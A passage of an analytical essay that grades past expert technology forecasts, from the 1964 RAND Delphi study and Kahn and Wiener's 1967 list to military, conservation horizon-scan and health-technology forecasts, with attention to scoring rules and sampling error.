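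That explanation is the closest the study comes to resolution criteria, and it makes the forecast possible to grade. In 2023 the psychologist Eka Roivainen gave ChatGPT the verbal part of a standard adult IQ test and estimated its score at 155. The panel was therefore at least 33 years too early, and somewhat more if the grader requires a full test with diagrams.

The more precise wording narrowed the gap between the quartiles from 40 years to 16. It clarified the question but gave the experts no information about how hard the machine would be to build, so they came to agree closely on a date that was badly wrong.

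Using an IQ score also replaced a large question with a much narrower one. When ChatGPT scored 155, it still failed riddles that a child could solve, so a reader in 1964 who took such a score as a sign that machines would soon rival people in general would have misread its meaning.

The science panel expected "automated language translators" between 1971 and 1975, and the automation panel expected grammatically correct ones a few years later. The first forecast was arguably right, because the US Air Force began using a program called Systran to translate Russian documents in 1970. The output was rough, and people used it to decide which documents to have translated properly. A US government committee had concluded in 1966 that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translators and cost twice as much, and research funding collapsed. Free machine translation reached the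 web in 1997, but its grammar became mostly correct only after Google and others switched to neural networks in 2016. The forecast was therefore on time if "translator" means a program that exists, more than 20 years early if it means one that the public can use, and about 40 years early if it means one that writes correctly.

The automation panel's other forecasts had mixed results. The panel expected stores to be linked directly to banks for credit checks sometime between 1974 and 1979. The company that became Visa began authorising card payments electronically in 1973. The panel also expected computers to interpret medical symptoms sometime between 1979 and 1990. MYCIN, a Stanford University program, did as well as specialists at choosing antibiotics in a test published in 1979, but hospitals never adopted it.

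The panel's forecast about jobs was wrong. It expected the automation of offices and services to displace a quarter of the workforce between 1974 and 1979, but American payrolls grew from about 58 million jobs in 1964 to about 90 million in 1979. Nearly all the respondents considered unemployment from automation a very serious problem, and a third expected social upheaval. One participant disagreed, in a comment that Gordon and Helmer printed in an appendix: "There is no relation between level of technology and level of employment." That is too sweeping, but it was a better guide to the 1970s than the panel's median forecast. Offices did buy computers, so the panel was wrong less about the technology than about what employers would do with it.

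### Space, weapons and money

The space panel predicted the Moon landing to within a year or so, but its forecasts for later events were off by decades. Gordon and Helmer combined the panels' medians to describe a world of 1984 with a permanent lunar base and a world of 2000 in which people had landed on Mars, neither of which has happened.

The experts agreed closely on developments expected within 15 years, and Gordon and Helmer attributed this to the firm timetable of the space programme. Forecasts that follow an agency's schedule will do well as long as the agency has the money. In 1970 NASA cancelled its last three planned Moon landings, which removed the basis for the panel's later dates. The experts probably misjudged the budget much more than the engineering.

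For most of its 32 systems, the weapons panel gave one date assuming that current policy continued and another assuming a crash programme. For more than half of the systems, a crash programme would have cut the waiting time by at least half. The experts then gave an unconditional date, which required them to guess whether the government would pay for a crash programme. They disagreed more on these dates, and their forecasts became about 30% less precise, measured by the gap between the quartiles.

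Dates conditional on funding are easier to grade, because a grader can look up what the government spent and check the forecast that applied. They also partly answer the objection that a forecast may fail only because somebody acted on it. *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting*, a paper that looks back on the RAND studies, argues that people should judge forecasts by how well they separate genuine uncertainty from avoidable uncertainty. The weapons panel did this better than the other five panels because it showed how much of the uncertainty about a date came from uncertainty about funding.

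### Errors in the other direction

The population panel's forecasts were also too low for years other than 2000. It expected 4.3 billion people in 1984, when there were nearly 4.8 billion, and about 8 billion in 2100, a level the world passed in 2022. The experts had expected birth rates to fall sooner than they did.

The war panel's forecast was one of the few in the study stated as a probability. Its median estimate of the chance of another major war was 10% within ten years and about 20% within 25. No world war followed, so the Brier scores are 0.01 and 0.04, far better than the 0.25 for answering 50%. But the two periods overlap, so the forecasts amount to little more than one event, and one event can't show whether 20% was about right. A panel that had said 1% would have scored even better, possibly only by luck.

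The study also missed technologies that its own experts had named. Early in the exercise, members of the automation panel suggested personal, pocket-size, high-speed computers and a permanent phone number for each individual, which together come close to describing a smartphone. Neither is among the 25 developments on the panel's final chart. Gordon and Helmer explain that they dropped some questions that seemed relatively unimportant and on which the experts disagreed widely, and they regretted not pressing harder for the reasons behind minority opinions. An item missing from a panel's forecasts may therefore have been suggested by an expert and cut by the organisers.

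### Later verdicts on the study

RAND's own retrospective, *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020), reports that many of the predictions came true, including artificial organs, oral contraception and language translators. It gives no score and ignores the predicted dates, except for population. It counts translators as a success although good ones came decades late, and the pill although it was already on sale at the time. It also attributes the working apes and the control of gravity to individual experts, but both were on the science panel's final list, with a median date of 2020 for the apes. Gordon and Helmer were surprised that the panel had not rejected gravity control outright.

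Gordon and R. H. Ament published a new set of technological forecasts in September 1969, according to the archive of the Institute for the Future. Ament also compared the 1964 and 1969 studies. After only five years, the comparison could show how far the experts' dates had moved, but for most items it was too early to know which date was better. In *Futures research* (1989), a retrospective, Gordon describes most of his early ideas about what the field would accomplish as naive.

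### Britain's survey of 1994

Measuring how early or late experts tend to be requires many more dated forecasts than this. Britain collected them in a 1994 Delphi survey for its first Technology Foresight Programme. Fifteen panels, each covering a part of the economy, wrote about 1,200 statements, and experts estimated when each statement would come true. Brandes (2009), in *The UK technology foresight programme*, assessed those estimates 15 years later.

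Fifteen years is a suitable interval for this kind of assessment because the early dates have passed and people in the industry still remember what happened and when. Planners can also use an assessment of dates to work out how many years to add to the next estimate, which they cannot do with Japan's realisation rates of about 70%.

Britain did not repeat the survey, so the 1994 estimates were the only ones of their kind that a British grader could test, and there were no successive surveys to check for repeated postponement. *Review and Analysis of National Foresight* (2003) describes a second cycle of the programme, from 1999 to 2002, with eight sector panels and three thematic ones. The organisers ended it early. Setting priorities for science and technology was still a major aim, but the organisers tended to play it down.

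### What a few dozen statements can show

Checking when something happened takes time, so graders of dated forecasts often check only a sample. If a grader checks 40 randomly chosen statements and finds that half came true on time, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points, so the true share for the whole survey could be anywhere from about 35% to 65%. With 100 statements, the margin is about 10 points.

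The real margin of error is usually wider, because forecasts in the same field tend to fail together. One fall in the oil price can make a dozen energy forecasts wrong. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of statements from each field and ρ measures how strongly their outcomes are linked, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). If the 40 statements come from four fields, ten from each, and ρ is 0.2, the divisor is 2.8. The sample is then worth about 14 independent statements, and the margin grows to about 26 percentage points. The ten RAND forecasts in the table are an even weaker basis for a percentage, because they are not a random sample.

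A small sample can still show whether forecast dates tended to be too early or too late. Suppose 30 of 40 forecast events happened after the dates by which experts had given them an even chance of happening. If the forecasts were independent, chance alone would make 30 or more events late about once in a thousand tries, so this result would be good evidence that the experts in those fields were too optimistic.

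Results from one field would be much weaker evidence about other fields. In Japan's surveys, energy topics tended to arrive later than forecast and many life-science topics seemed to arrive earlier, so a grader who sampled only energy would have found the forecasts far too optimistic, while one who sampled only life science might have found them too pessimistic.

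## Long-range forecasts pooled from many sources

Some researchers have collected forecasts from many reports, books and articles and scored them together. For forecasts more than ten years ahead, their results range from 14% to 76% correct.

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) found the lowest accuracy, in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. Kott and Perconti (2018) found the highest, in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. Two other studies found accuracy between these. Albright (2002) scored a well-known list from 1967 in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, and Parente and Anderson-Parente (2011) revisited a Delphi panel after 30 years.

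| Graders | Forecasts | A forecast counts as right if | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | Technology forecasts from many documents | The event came within 30% of the horizon on either side of the stated year | About 38% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond |
| Albright | 100 innovations listed in 1967 for the year 2000 | Eight judges rated it "okay" or better on average | About 45% |
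| Parente and Anderson-Parente | 18 Delphi scenarios from 1981 | The panel correctly said whether it would happen by 2011 | 72% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military forecasts for 2020 | A working system existed anywhere by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |

The rules account for much of the spread, and most of the rest probably comes from which forecasts the researchers chose.

### A window that grows with the horizon

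The horizon is the number of years between a forecast and the date it gives. Under the 30% rule, a ten-year forecast can miss by three years and still count as correct, and a 30-year forecast can miss by nine. The success rate fell sharply for horizons beyond ten years, even though the allowed error was larger.

Mullins, a member of the same team, later ran a follow-up for Open Philanthropy, a US grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) took forecasts looking at least ten years ahead from 16 documents and could establish the outcome of 435. Under the same rule, 34% of the ten-year forecasts succeeded, as did 33% of those for 11 to 20 years and 36% of those for longer periods. The success rate did not decline as forecasts looked further ahead, and the long-range rate was more than double the earlier 14%.

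The choice of documents may explain the difference. The same graders applied the same rule to a NASA outlook from the 1970s, which scored 68%, and the RAND study of 1964, which scored 16% or 18% (Mullins prints 11 successes out of 61, but a percentage that matches 10). The follow-up also covered population, energy and the economy, but its wider scope doesn't explain the difference, because its technology forecasts scored 37%.

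This also weakens the main conclusion, that trend analysis beats expert opinion by 48% to 16%. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from the RAND study, and the quantitative trend forecasts came from three documents, one of them a United Nations projection of urban and rural populations. The size of a city is much easier to forecast than the arrival of fusion power, so the comparison is weak evidence of how panels would do on the trend analysts' questions.

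Fye's team had concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods at predicting when. But in the follow-up, only 19 of the 58 events predicted by experts had happened by 2018, compared with 52 of the 78 predicted from quantitative trends. Again, the difference could be due to the RAND study's subjects.

Two of Mullins's other findings are less secure than they look:

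- **Every method beat an uninformed guess.** Mullins puts the success rate of a guess at 21%, and the experts scored 17% after the removal of outliers. The statistical test asked whether any method was significantly worse than guessing. None was, but that doesn't show that they were all better. A guess also does better at long range, where the window is wider. By Mullins's formula it would succeed 12% of the time at ten years and 38% at 36 years.
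- **Forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late.** Mullins could measure an error in years only for the 236 events that had happened. The other 187 forecasts dropped out of the calculation, although many of them must have been for things that were still to come. Forecasts that were far too early were therefore the likeliest to go uncounted. The 19 events from the experts' forecasts that had happened came six years sooner than forecast on average, but two-thirds of the experts' events had not happened at all.

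### The 1967 list and a Delphi panel

Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, published a list of 100 "very likely" innovations in their 1967 book *The Year 2000*. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, explains how Albright scored it. Eight experts rated each forecast on a scale from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?"), where 2 meant "Okay" and 3 meant "Not Yet", and a forecast passed if its average was 2 or lower. This is fairly strict, since a forecast rated "Okay" by seven judges and "Not Yet" by one would average 2.125 and fail.

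The judges passed about 45 of the 100 forecasts. They rated pervasive business use of computers and direct satellite broadcasts to homes among the best, and human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives among the worst.

Kahn and Wiener had expected to do much better, writing that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates. Muehlhauser considered whether they meant something weaker, but they described the "less likely" innovations on their next list as even-money bets "give or take a factor of five". That implies chances of 17% to 83%, so they must have thought the first 100 innovations more than 83% likely. By that reading they were extremely overconfident.

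Parente and Anderson-Parente's study is the only one of the four that tested a true Delphi panel. According to Kott and Perconti, the panel predicted in 1981 that nine of 18 possible developments in mental health care would occur and the other nine would not. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions were right.

A person tossing a coin would get 13 or more of the 18 predictions right about one time in 20, so the panel probably knew something. But 18 predictions are too few to say how much, and its true rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 90%. The panel also got credit for correctly saying that some things would not happen, and Mullins's study included no forecasts of that kind. The panel's 72% measures how well it judged whether something would happen within 30 years, and doesn't show how accurate a particular date would be.

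### Military forecasts for 2020

Kott was chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory, and Perconti was its director. They searched for works published between 1990 and 2000 that described the military technology of 2020, and kept five: a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book by the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon, papers from an Army project, and a novel by Ralph Peters, an Army intelligence officer.

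Kott and Perconti extracted 81 statements from these. Ten senior Army scientists scored the statements in their own fields from 0 ("not true at all") to 1 ("entirely true"), and four to ten of them scored each one. Where the scores differed, Kott and Perconti settled on the prevailing view and gave extra weight to the scientists who knew the field best. The average score was 0.76.

Their other figures imply that about 56 statements, or 69%, were entirely true. They also give a score of 89% for statements that pointed to a promising direction of research. A forecast can count toward that score even if nobody has built what it described, so the score is a very weak measure of accuracy.

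The 76% figure is not evidence about expert panels, because four of the five sources were by individual writers and the fifth, the Army project, was a group study but not a Delphi survey.

Kott and Perconti also removed forecasters' qualifiers. If a forecaster said a technology might become available provided research went well, they scored it as a prediction that the technology would be available. This can raise or lower a forecaster's score, but either way the score is for a claim the forecaster didn't make. Mullins discarded forecasts that said only that something "may" or "could" happen.

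The test was generous, because a system counted if it had passed its final trials, was on sale or was in use, even experimentally, in any technologically advanced country. Kott and Perconti wanted to separate technical progress from politics, since armies often wait for a war before they buy new equipment. This test suits a laboratory deciding what to research, but it is a poor guide to what equipment soldiers will have.

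Some of the technologies already existed when they were forecast. One forecast from 1996 was that multispectral sensors, which record several bands of light, would be available, but Landsat satellites had carried them since 1972. Another, from O'Hanlon's book, was that satellites and aircraft such as JSTARS would track enemy forces, which JSTARS had already done in the 1991 Gulf War.

Other statements contradict each other. O'Hanlon expected no laser weapons on ground or air platforms, while Peters and the magazine article expected aircraft to have lasers that could destroy other aircraft. One side was almost certain to be right, but a reader in 2000 could not have known which.

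The graders worked for the organisation whose research such forecasts are meant to guide, and Kott and Perconti concluded that the forecasts were accurate enough for that purpose. There is no sign that the graders' employment influenced the scores, but people do seem to grade their own side generously. On his blog, Hinesight, the futurist Andy Hines reported that he and his colleagues had been about 67% accurate and that the inventor Ray Kurzweil had claimed 78% for himself. Hines contrasted these figures with the results from Albright's panel. A much smaller problem is that the grading took place two years before 2020, so it probably missed a few late successes.

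Kott and Perconti did not count technologies that the forecasts missed, and acknowledged that failing to foresee a weapon is as serious as wrongly predicting one. Their 81 statements mention palm-sized drones for front-line troops and swarms of armed drones, but none describes irregular fighters turning shop-bought drones into bombers, as the Islamic State group did in Iraq in 2016.

### The same forecasts under two rules

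The table applies both rules to three forecasts, two from Kott and Perconti's list and one from the RAND study.

| Forecast | Made in, for | What happened | 30% window | Fye rule | Kott rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A robotic ground vehicle will work as a scout | 1991, for 2020 | 2002, when US soldiers sent robots into Afghan caves | 2011–2029 | Wrong | Right |
| A tank will have an unmanned gun mount and a crew of three in the hull | 1991, for 2020 | 2015, when Russia showed the T-14 | 2011–2029 | Right | Right |
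| Global satellite communications | 1964, for 1968 | 1969 | 1967–1969 | Right | Wrong |

The two rules give the same result for only one forecast, the tank, and only if a few test vehicles count. Russia has not put the T-14 into mass production.

The rules differ most in how they score technologies that arrive early. For the five military sources, the 30% window opens between 2011 and 2014, so every system already working by 2010 would count as a failure instead of a success. Nobody has rescored all 81 statements this way, but the average would fall sharply.

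The Fye rule is too harsh on some forecasts because it penalizes early arrivals. A forecast that armies will have robotic scouts in 2020 doesn't rule out their having them in 2010. The Kott rule accepts early arrivals, but it also credits forecasts of technology that already existed. An extreme case is the RAND panel's forecast that soldiers would have a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984. The bazooka had done that job since 1942, so the forecast passes under the Kott rule and misses by 42 years under the Fye rule. Mullins's graders suspected that they had misunderstood the forecast. A fairer rule would accept early arrivals but exclude anything that existed when the forecaster wrote.

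### Information and physical technologies

The studies agree most clearly that forecasts about information technology are more accurate than forecasts about physical technology. Albright's judges rated about 80% of the computing and communication forecasts as right, and under 50% in every other field. In Kott and Perconti's study, the average score was 0.87 for the 38 statements on sensing, command and cyber warfare, and 0.65 for the 43 on weapons, protection and vehicles. Forecasts about weapons that hit targets in the shooter's direct view scored only 0.50. Fye's team found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, and in Japan's surveys information technology had the smallest average delay.

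Albright's explanation is that computing already had steady trends of rising capability and falling cost in 1967, which forecasters could extend. Kahn and Wiener could not do this for hibernation. Kott and Perconti thought the reasons were far from obvious.

Computing's lead over other fields may come partly from the scoring. If a technology improves faster than the experts expect, it arrives early, and a forecast that it will arrive "by 2000" or "by 2020" still counts as correct. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, argued that anyone projecting past trends forward in 1966 would have expected too much progress almost everywhere, and too little only in electronics. Some of computing's high score may therefore reflect fast progress rather than good forecasting. This can't account for the whole lead, because Fye's team penalised early arrivals and still found an advantage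 for computers.

The military gap is also less certain than its statistics suggest. Kott and Perconti calculated that a difference this large would arise by chance less than once in 200 tries, but they treated the statements as independent. About half of the 16 statements on command and control describe versions of one idea, a shared live picture of the battlefield, so nearly all of them came true once that idea succeeded.

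Some forecasts for information technology were also too optimistic. In *A brief history of the future of manufacturing*, Youtie, Shapira and colleagues (2007) reviewed five decades of American forecasts. They found that the integration technologies of the 1980s fell short of expectations, while companies adopted the internet in the 1990s much faster than forecasters had expected. The RAND panel's forecast of a machine with a high IQ score was more than 30 years too early. Steady trends in computing power helped people foresee cheap computers but not predict when a computer would be able to reason.

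### TechCast's three years

TechCast, a project led by the American management scholar William Halal, runs an ongoing online Delphi survey. *Forecasting the Technology Revolution* (Halal, 2013) describes it as combining background trends with the judgement of experts around the world. The experts estimate when each technology will reach a given level of use, such as 30% adoption in industrialised countries.

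Kott and Perconti cite Halal for an average error of "+3/-1 years" at a ten-year horizon, but a set of slides by Halal (2016) gives "+1/-3 years", so the direction of the error is unclear.

In KMWorld's *The Future of the Future*, TechCast addresses the accuracy of its results by reporting that the variation among its forecasts averages three years either way, with a standard deviation of 4.3 years. These figures may not measure accuracy. Variation among forecasts measures how consistent they are with each other, so a panel that always gave the same wrong year would have none.

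The article adds that several technologies had arrived, all within about three years of their forecast dates. This is evidence of accuracy, but it leaves out any technologies that were due and had not arrived. TechCast also finds it compelling that its results held steady while its panel changed. This suggests the dates don't depend on a few individuals, though new members could share the old members' optimism.

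Even if the 4.3 years measured errors around the true date, and those errors followed a bell curve, only about half of the forecasts would fall within three years of that date, which is the window in the Fye rule for a ten-year forecast.

### Muehlhauser's review and the replies

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for evidence that Open Philanthropy could use in its planning, and concluded that one can learn very little from past forecasting exercises. He also found it hard to learn from the Mullins study, which he had commissioned.

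Vague wording is one of his reasons. The RAND experts forecast a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991, and the forecast came true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people. Precise forecasts can also be hard to check. For a 1967 forecast of the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, the graders found two sources that disagreed substantially, and one of them counted only people aged 15 and over.

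Like most technology outlooks, these forecasts rarely came with probabilities. Almost nobody recorded what a simple method, such as extending a trend or polling educated non-experts, would have predicted at the time. Mullins used a random guess as the baseline instead, but Muehlhauser did not find it convincing.

He adds that few of the forecasters had much incentive to be accurate, since even the best-known studies apparently had no plan to check the results. Japan's later surveys are an exception. None of the studies was an experiment, so a difference between two methods may come from the questions, as it probably does between RAND and the trend analysts.

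These objections apply most to ranking forecasting methods or quoting one percentage as the accuracy of long-range forecasting. They matter less for spotting large biases. Kahn and Wiener were clearly overconfident, even without a baseline for comparison, because the share of their forecasts that came true was about 40 points below the rough probability they gave.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *How feasible is long-range forecasting?* objected that the question is too general, since the answer is trivially yes for some forecasts and trivially no for others, and suggested starting with the easiest cases if the aim is to show that long-range forecasting is possible at all. This is a good point, and it fits Mullins's data, where scores vary more between subjects and documents than between forecast horizons.

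Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, was more optimistic. His 2022 essay *The track record of futurists seems … fine*, which EA Forum's *Long-range forecasting* lists alongside Muehlhauser's, relied on outside researchers' scoring of predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Like Kott and Perconti's study, it is about individuals, and famous ones, so it does not show how well panels predict.

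The best reply so far comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose earlier work had come closest to meeting Muehlhauser's requirements, in Muehlhauser's own view. Tetlock's experts gave probabilities for questions with clear answers, so their forecasts can be compared with chance. In 2023 he and his colleagues published results for forecasts up to 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. Both subjects move slowly and usually nothing happens, so the results may not apply to fast-moving technologies.

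## Horizon scans in conservation and health care

Most of the failed forecasts that gave dates predicted developments too early. Horizon scans mostly avoid this error because their panels look for developments that few people have noticed and usually don't say when they will matter. A panel can still warn about something that comes to nothing, or overlook something important.

The best-documented series of scans began after conservationists failed to discuss the environmental costs of biofuels. In 2006 President George W. Bush announced a biofuels programme in his State of the Union address, and the European Union adopted similar policies. The costs became clear only much later. *Conservation issues on the horizon* (Sutherland and Ockendon, 2019) reports that this persuaded Sutherland, a Cambridge zoologist, that his colleagues could have foreseen the problem if they had been looking. He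 organised the first global conservation scan in 2009, and a panel has published 15 topics every year since.

### How the panel chooses 15 topics

The procedure is a modified Delphi survey with a meeting in the middle. Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues, in *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*, describe the latest round:

1. Each of 26 scientists, practitioners and policymakers submitted two to five little-known issues that might affect conservation within five to ten years. They asked about 700 other people for ideas. The organisers merged duplicates and removed six issues about current funding changes, which cut the list from 96 to 88.
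2. Each participant privately gave every issue a single score from 1 to 1,000 for novelty and potential impact together. The organisers converted the scores to ranks.
3. The organisers singled out three issues as too well known, because more than 55% of the panel had heard of them. Participants could argue for keeping an issue, and 35 went forward.
4. Participants researched four or five issues that other people had submitted. The panel then discussed all 35 at a workshop and scored each one again.
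5. The 15 issues with the best median ranks made the final list.

The conservation scans differ from the Horizon Reports and Gartner's charts mainly in scoring novelty together with impact. In the 2009 scan, a score of 10 meant "poorly known and potentially important", and a score of 1 went to anything well known, however serious. Publicity therefore counts against a topic. Sutherland, Bennett and colleagues report in *A horizon scan of global biological conservation issues for 2024* that conservationists submitted four AI topics in 2023, the year Gartner put generative AI at the peak of its hype cycle, and that none passed the first screening.

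The organisers switched from mean to median scores to reduce bias, since one enthusiast can pull up a mean. But medians also hide minority views, as they did in Japan's surveys, which is a drawback when the aim is to find what most people have missed. To guard against this, participants can rescue low-ranked issues. They rescued six in 2009, but no more than one in each of the scans for 2024, 2025 and 2026.

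The organisers of the 2024 scan included five topics generated by AI models, without telling most of the panel. One reached the workshop, where it ranked 24th, and none made the final list. This is weak evidence about AI's ability to find topics, because about a fifth of the other submissions made the list, and five topics with the same chance would all have missed it about one time in three.

### The 2009 topics ten years later

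In *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2010*, Sutherland, Clout and colleagues began with 61 issues, discussed 41 and published 15. The 15 included microplastics, laboratory-grown meat, nanosilver in wastewater, biochar (charcoal added to soil to store carbon), loss of oxygen in the oceans and the spread of invasive lionfish.

After the tenth scan, *Ten years on* (Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues, 2019) reviewed how the 15 topics had developed in the scientific literature and the news media.

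| Effect after ten years | Topics | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Widespread | 5 | 33% |
| Moderate | 6 | 40% |
| Low | 1 | 7% |
| Had not emerged | 3 | 20% |

The five topics with widespread effects included microplastics, synthetic meat and the use of mobile phones to observe the environment. Changes in denitrifying bacteria, which remove nitrogen from coastal waters, did not grow in importance. The evidence for that entry came mainly from sediment in one bay in Rhode Island, while the entry on microplastics cited a 25-fold rise in plastic production over 40 years.

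The panel scores 73% if moderate effects count as success and 33% if they don't. With only 15 topics, the margin of error on the 73% runs from about 45% to 92%. Sutherland and Ockendon's summary that almost all the issues had become more important slightly overstates the result, since three of the 15 had not emerged.

Eight of the review's nine authors had sat on the 2009 panel, so they were largely grading their own choices. They also graded only the 15 topics the panel had chosen. Following up the 46 rejected topics would test the panel's judgement better. If 70% of those had also become important, the scoring and discussion would have added nothing to the original suggestions.

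The review measured attention in journals and the news, which suits microplastics well. The United States banned plastic microbeads in wash-off cosmetics in a 2015 law, and Britain followed in 2018. Synthetic meat is a less convincing success because it drew attention without having the environmental effects that put it on the list. The 2009 panel thought it might reduce greenhouse gases from livestock and the demand for farmland, but nobody was selling it in early 2019. A restaurant in Singapore served the first commercial portions in December 2020, and sales are still tiny.

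Some topics were also less novel than the scoring suggests. Lionfish, for example, had been in American waters since 1992 and were established across most of the northern Caribbean by 2009. Sutherland and Ockendon cite the lionfish as a good topic because it is specific, which makes it easier to act on. It was a useful warning about how far the fish might spread, but the invasion was already under way.

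Sutherland and colleagues also examined whether 12 conservation organisations had become involved in the topics. The share working on each topic rose for nine and fell for six. Only four topics had little or no effect, so the share must have fallen for at least two that turned out to matter, even though the scan may have given organisations enough warning.

### Later reviews

The annual scans now include a short review of the topics from ten years earlier. These reviews are much less systematic than the one in 2019, and the organisers' choice of what to discuss affects the results.

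Sutherland and colleagues report mixed results for the 2014 topics. Projects to remove invasive mammals from islands had become larger, as the panel expected, but probiotics to protect amphibians from disease were still in the laboratory, and snake fungal disease had "seemingly not emerged".

The next review is less informative because it mainly lists successes. Sutherland, Brotherton and colleagues, in *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2025*, describe it as a summary of the 2015 issues that the panel had correctly identified as growing in impact. They also say that many issues in the scans become more important, but the review can't show how many did not.

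One of those successes is doubtful. The 2015 scan cited an expectation that 2% of the world's passenger cars might be electric by 2020. Sutherland and colleagues say that adoption "far exceeded projections", because electric cars made up about 5% of sales in 2020. But the projection was for all cars in use. About 10 million electric cars were in use at the end of 2020, roughly 1% of the total and about half the projected share.

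The 2026 scan looks back at six of the 2016 issues. Its organisers say that one of them, the rise of artificial superintelligence, has developed rapidly. They cite conservationists' use of AI to identify species and to process images and recordings, which doesn't require superintelligence. The panel deserves credit for choosing AI seven years before ChatGPT, but the organisers are assessing a broader claim about AI, which was easier to get right than the rise of superintelligence.

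Fishing in the Arctic is harder to grade. The 2016 panel warned that melting ice could open the central Arctic Ocean to unregulated fishing. An international agreement that took effect in 2021 bans such fishing for at least 16 years, so the threat has not materialised. A grader could call the panel's forecast a false alarm or a successful warning. The scan probably had little to do with the ban, because the five countries around the Arctic Ocean agreed in July 2015, months before the panel's list came out, to keep their own fleets away until there were rules. Sutherland and colleagues accept that they cannot tell whether including an issue in a scan affected what happened to it.

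### Scanning for new treatments

Health services scan for a more immediate reason, to give hospitals and insurers time to budget for new drugs and devices and to train staff. *Past speculations of the future* (Doos, Packer and colleagues, 2016) uses "horizon scanning" for technologies less than about three years away, which are usually in late-stage development, and "forecasting" for longer periods. A health scan of this kind is easier to check than a conservation scan because it implies a launch date.

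Doos and colleagues reviewed 15 studies that forecast health technologies 3 to 20 years ahead. Experts took part in 13 of them, and surveys were the most common method. An initial search found only two studies of how accurate such forecasts were:

- **Cancer drugs.** Douw and Vondeling tested how well cancer specialists could judge the impact of new drugs over five years. The specialists were good at recognising drugs that would not matter much, but they missed 37% of those that needed guidance for their use.
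- **Four technologies.** Lerner and colleagues checked 20 predictions about proton therapy, a breast-screening scan, robot-assisted cancer surgery and a method of replacing heart valves through a blood vessel. Five were inaccurate. The researchers blamed poor information about when the technologies would be available, unusual licensing decisions and the difficulty of predicting what insurers would pay.

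The two studies measure different things, so 63% and 75% are not comparable. The cancer result is more worrying for a health service. Most new drugs have a modest impact, so a panel can be right about most of them and still miss the few that require preparation. For example, if 20 of 100 new drugs turned out to be important, a panel that dismissed all 100 would be right 80% of the time but miss every important drug.

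Many more forecasts could be tested. Doos, Packer and colleagues (2017), in *Past speculations of future health technologies*, extracted 685 technologies from the same 15 studies, with an average horizon of 11.6 years. They classified the technologies by type and purpose but left checking the forecasts' accuracy for later work.

### Forecasts for Alzheimer's and heart disease

One American study did look for missed technologies. In 2001, panels of doctors and scientists estimated how likely each possible breakthrough on a list was to be in widespread clinical use within 20 years. Shekelle and Goldman (2018), in *Development of a Group Judgment Process for Forecasts of Health Care Innovations*, asked new panels to grade the forecasts for Alzheimer's disease and heart disease after about 17 years. The new panels deliberately included some original members.

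| Grade | Alzheimer's disease | Heart disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to correct | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Directionally correct | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Not correct | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Important but missed | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Of the 17 forecasts, 15 (88%) were at least directionally correct, and 59% were close to correct. Counting the three missed innovations as errors lowers the first figure to 75%.

The grading rules were lenient. A breakthrough that had run into serious difficulties could still count as directionally correct if research on it was active. The graders gave the Alzheimer's panel a B+ even though none of the five breakthroughs it had assigned a 30% or 40% chance had happened.

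The panel's probabilities for the Alzheimer's forecasts have a Brier score of 0.13, better than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time but worse than the perfect zero for predicting that nothing would work. They imply about two breakthroughs among the five, and there were none. If the probabilities were right and the five outcomes were independent, the chance of getting none was about 10%. The panel was therefore probably somewhat too optimistic, but five forecasts are too few to establish that.

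The heart panel gave a 100% chance that magnetic resonance scans would replace the usual way of imaging the heart's arteries, in which doctors thread a tube into them. Some hospitals did adopt a non-invasive scan, but of a different kind. Like the Japanese experts who forecast a worldwide ISDN network, the panel identified the need but chose the wrong technology. The graders marked the forecast wrong, so it got the worst possible Brier score.

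The panel was right to be sceptical about transplanting animal organs, which it gave a 1% to 3% chance. A journal article from 2000 predicted that replacement hearts, mechanical or from pigs, would be commonplace by 2009. Surgeons first put a genetically modified pig heart into a living patient in January 2022, and he died two months later. Shekelle and Goldman found that most other articles from around 2000 were either vague or more optimistic than their panels. The comparison is useful, but they made it afterwards and mostly with articles by one or two authors.

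The missed innovations were brain scans that show the proteins associated with Alzheimer's disease, heart valves inserted through a blood vessel, and pacemakers that coordinate the two sides of the heart. They were near-term possibilities in 2001. American regulators approved the first such pacemaker that August, and the French cardiologist Alain Cribier and his team inserted the first valve of this kind in a patient in April 2002.

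Shekelle and Goldman suspect that the 2001 panels missed these innovations because they lacked the right specialists. The heart panel had no interventional cardiologist (a specialist who treats the heart through blood vessels instead of by open surgery), and the Alzheimer's panel had no imaging expert. In the conservation scans, by contrast, Sutherland and colleagues found little relationship between participants' expertise and the topics they identified over ten years, perhaps because the participants ask hundreds of outsiders for ideas. But this finding doesn't cover topics that nobody suggested, which is where a missing specialist matters most. Sutherland and Ockendon say they have struggled to find people with a broad grasp of new technologies.

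The number of misses also depends on how many graders had to agree. For heart disease, the graders considered 11 candidates and required a two-thirds majority to call one a missed innovation. Drug-coated stents and a new generation of blood-thinning pills fell just short, although both are now standard treatments. Requiring only a simple majority might have at least doubled the number of misses.

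### Giving up the date

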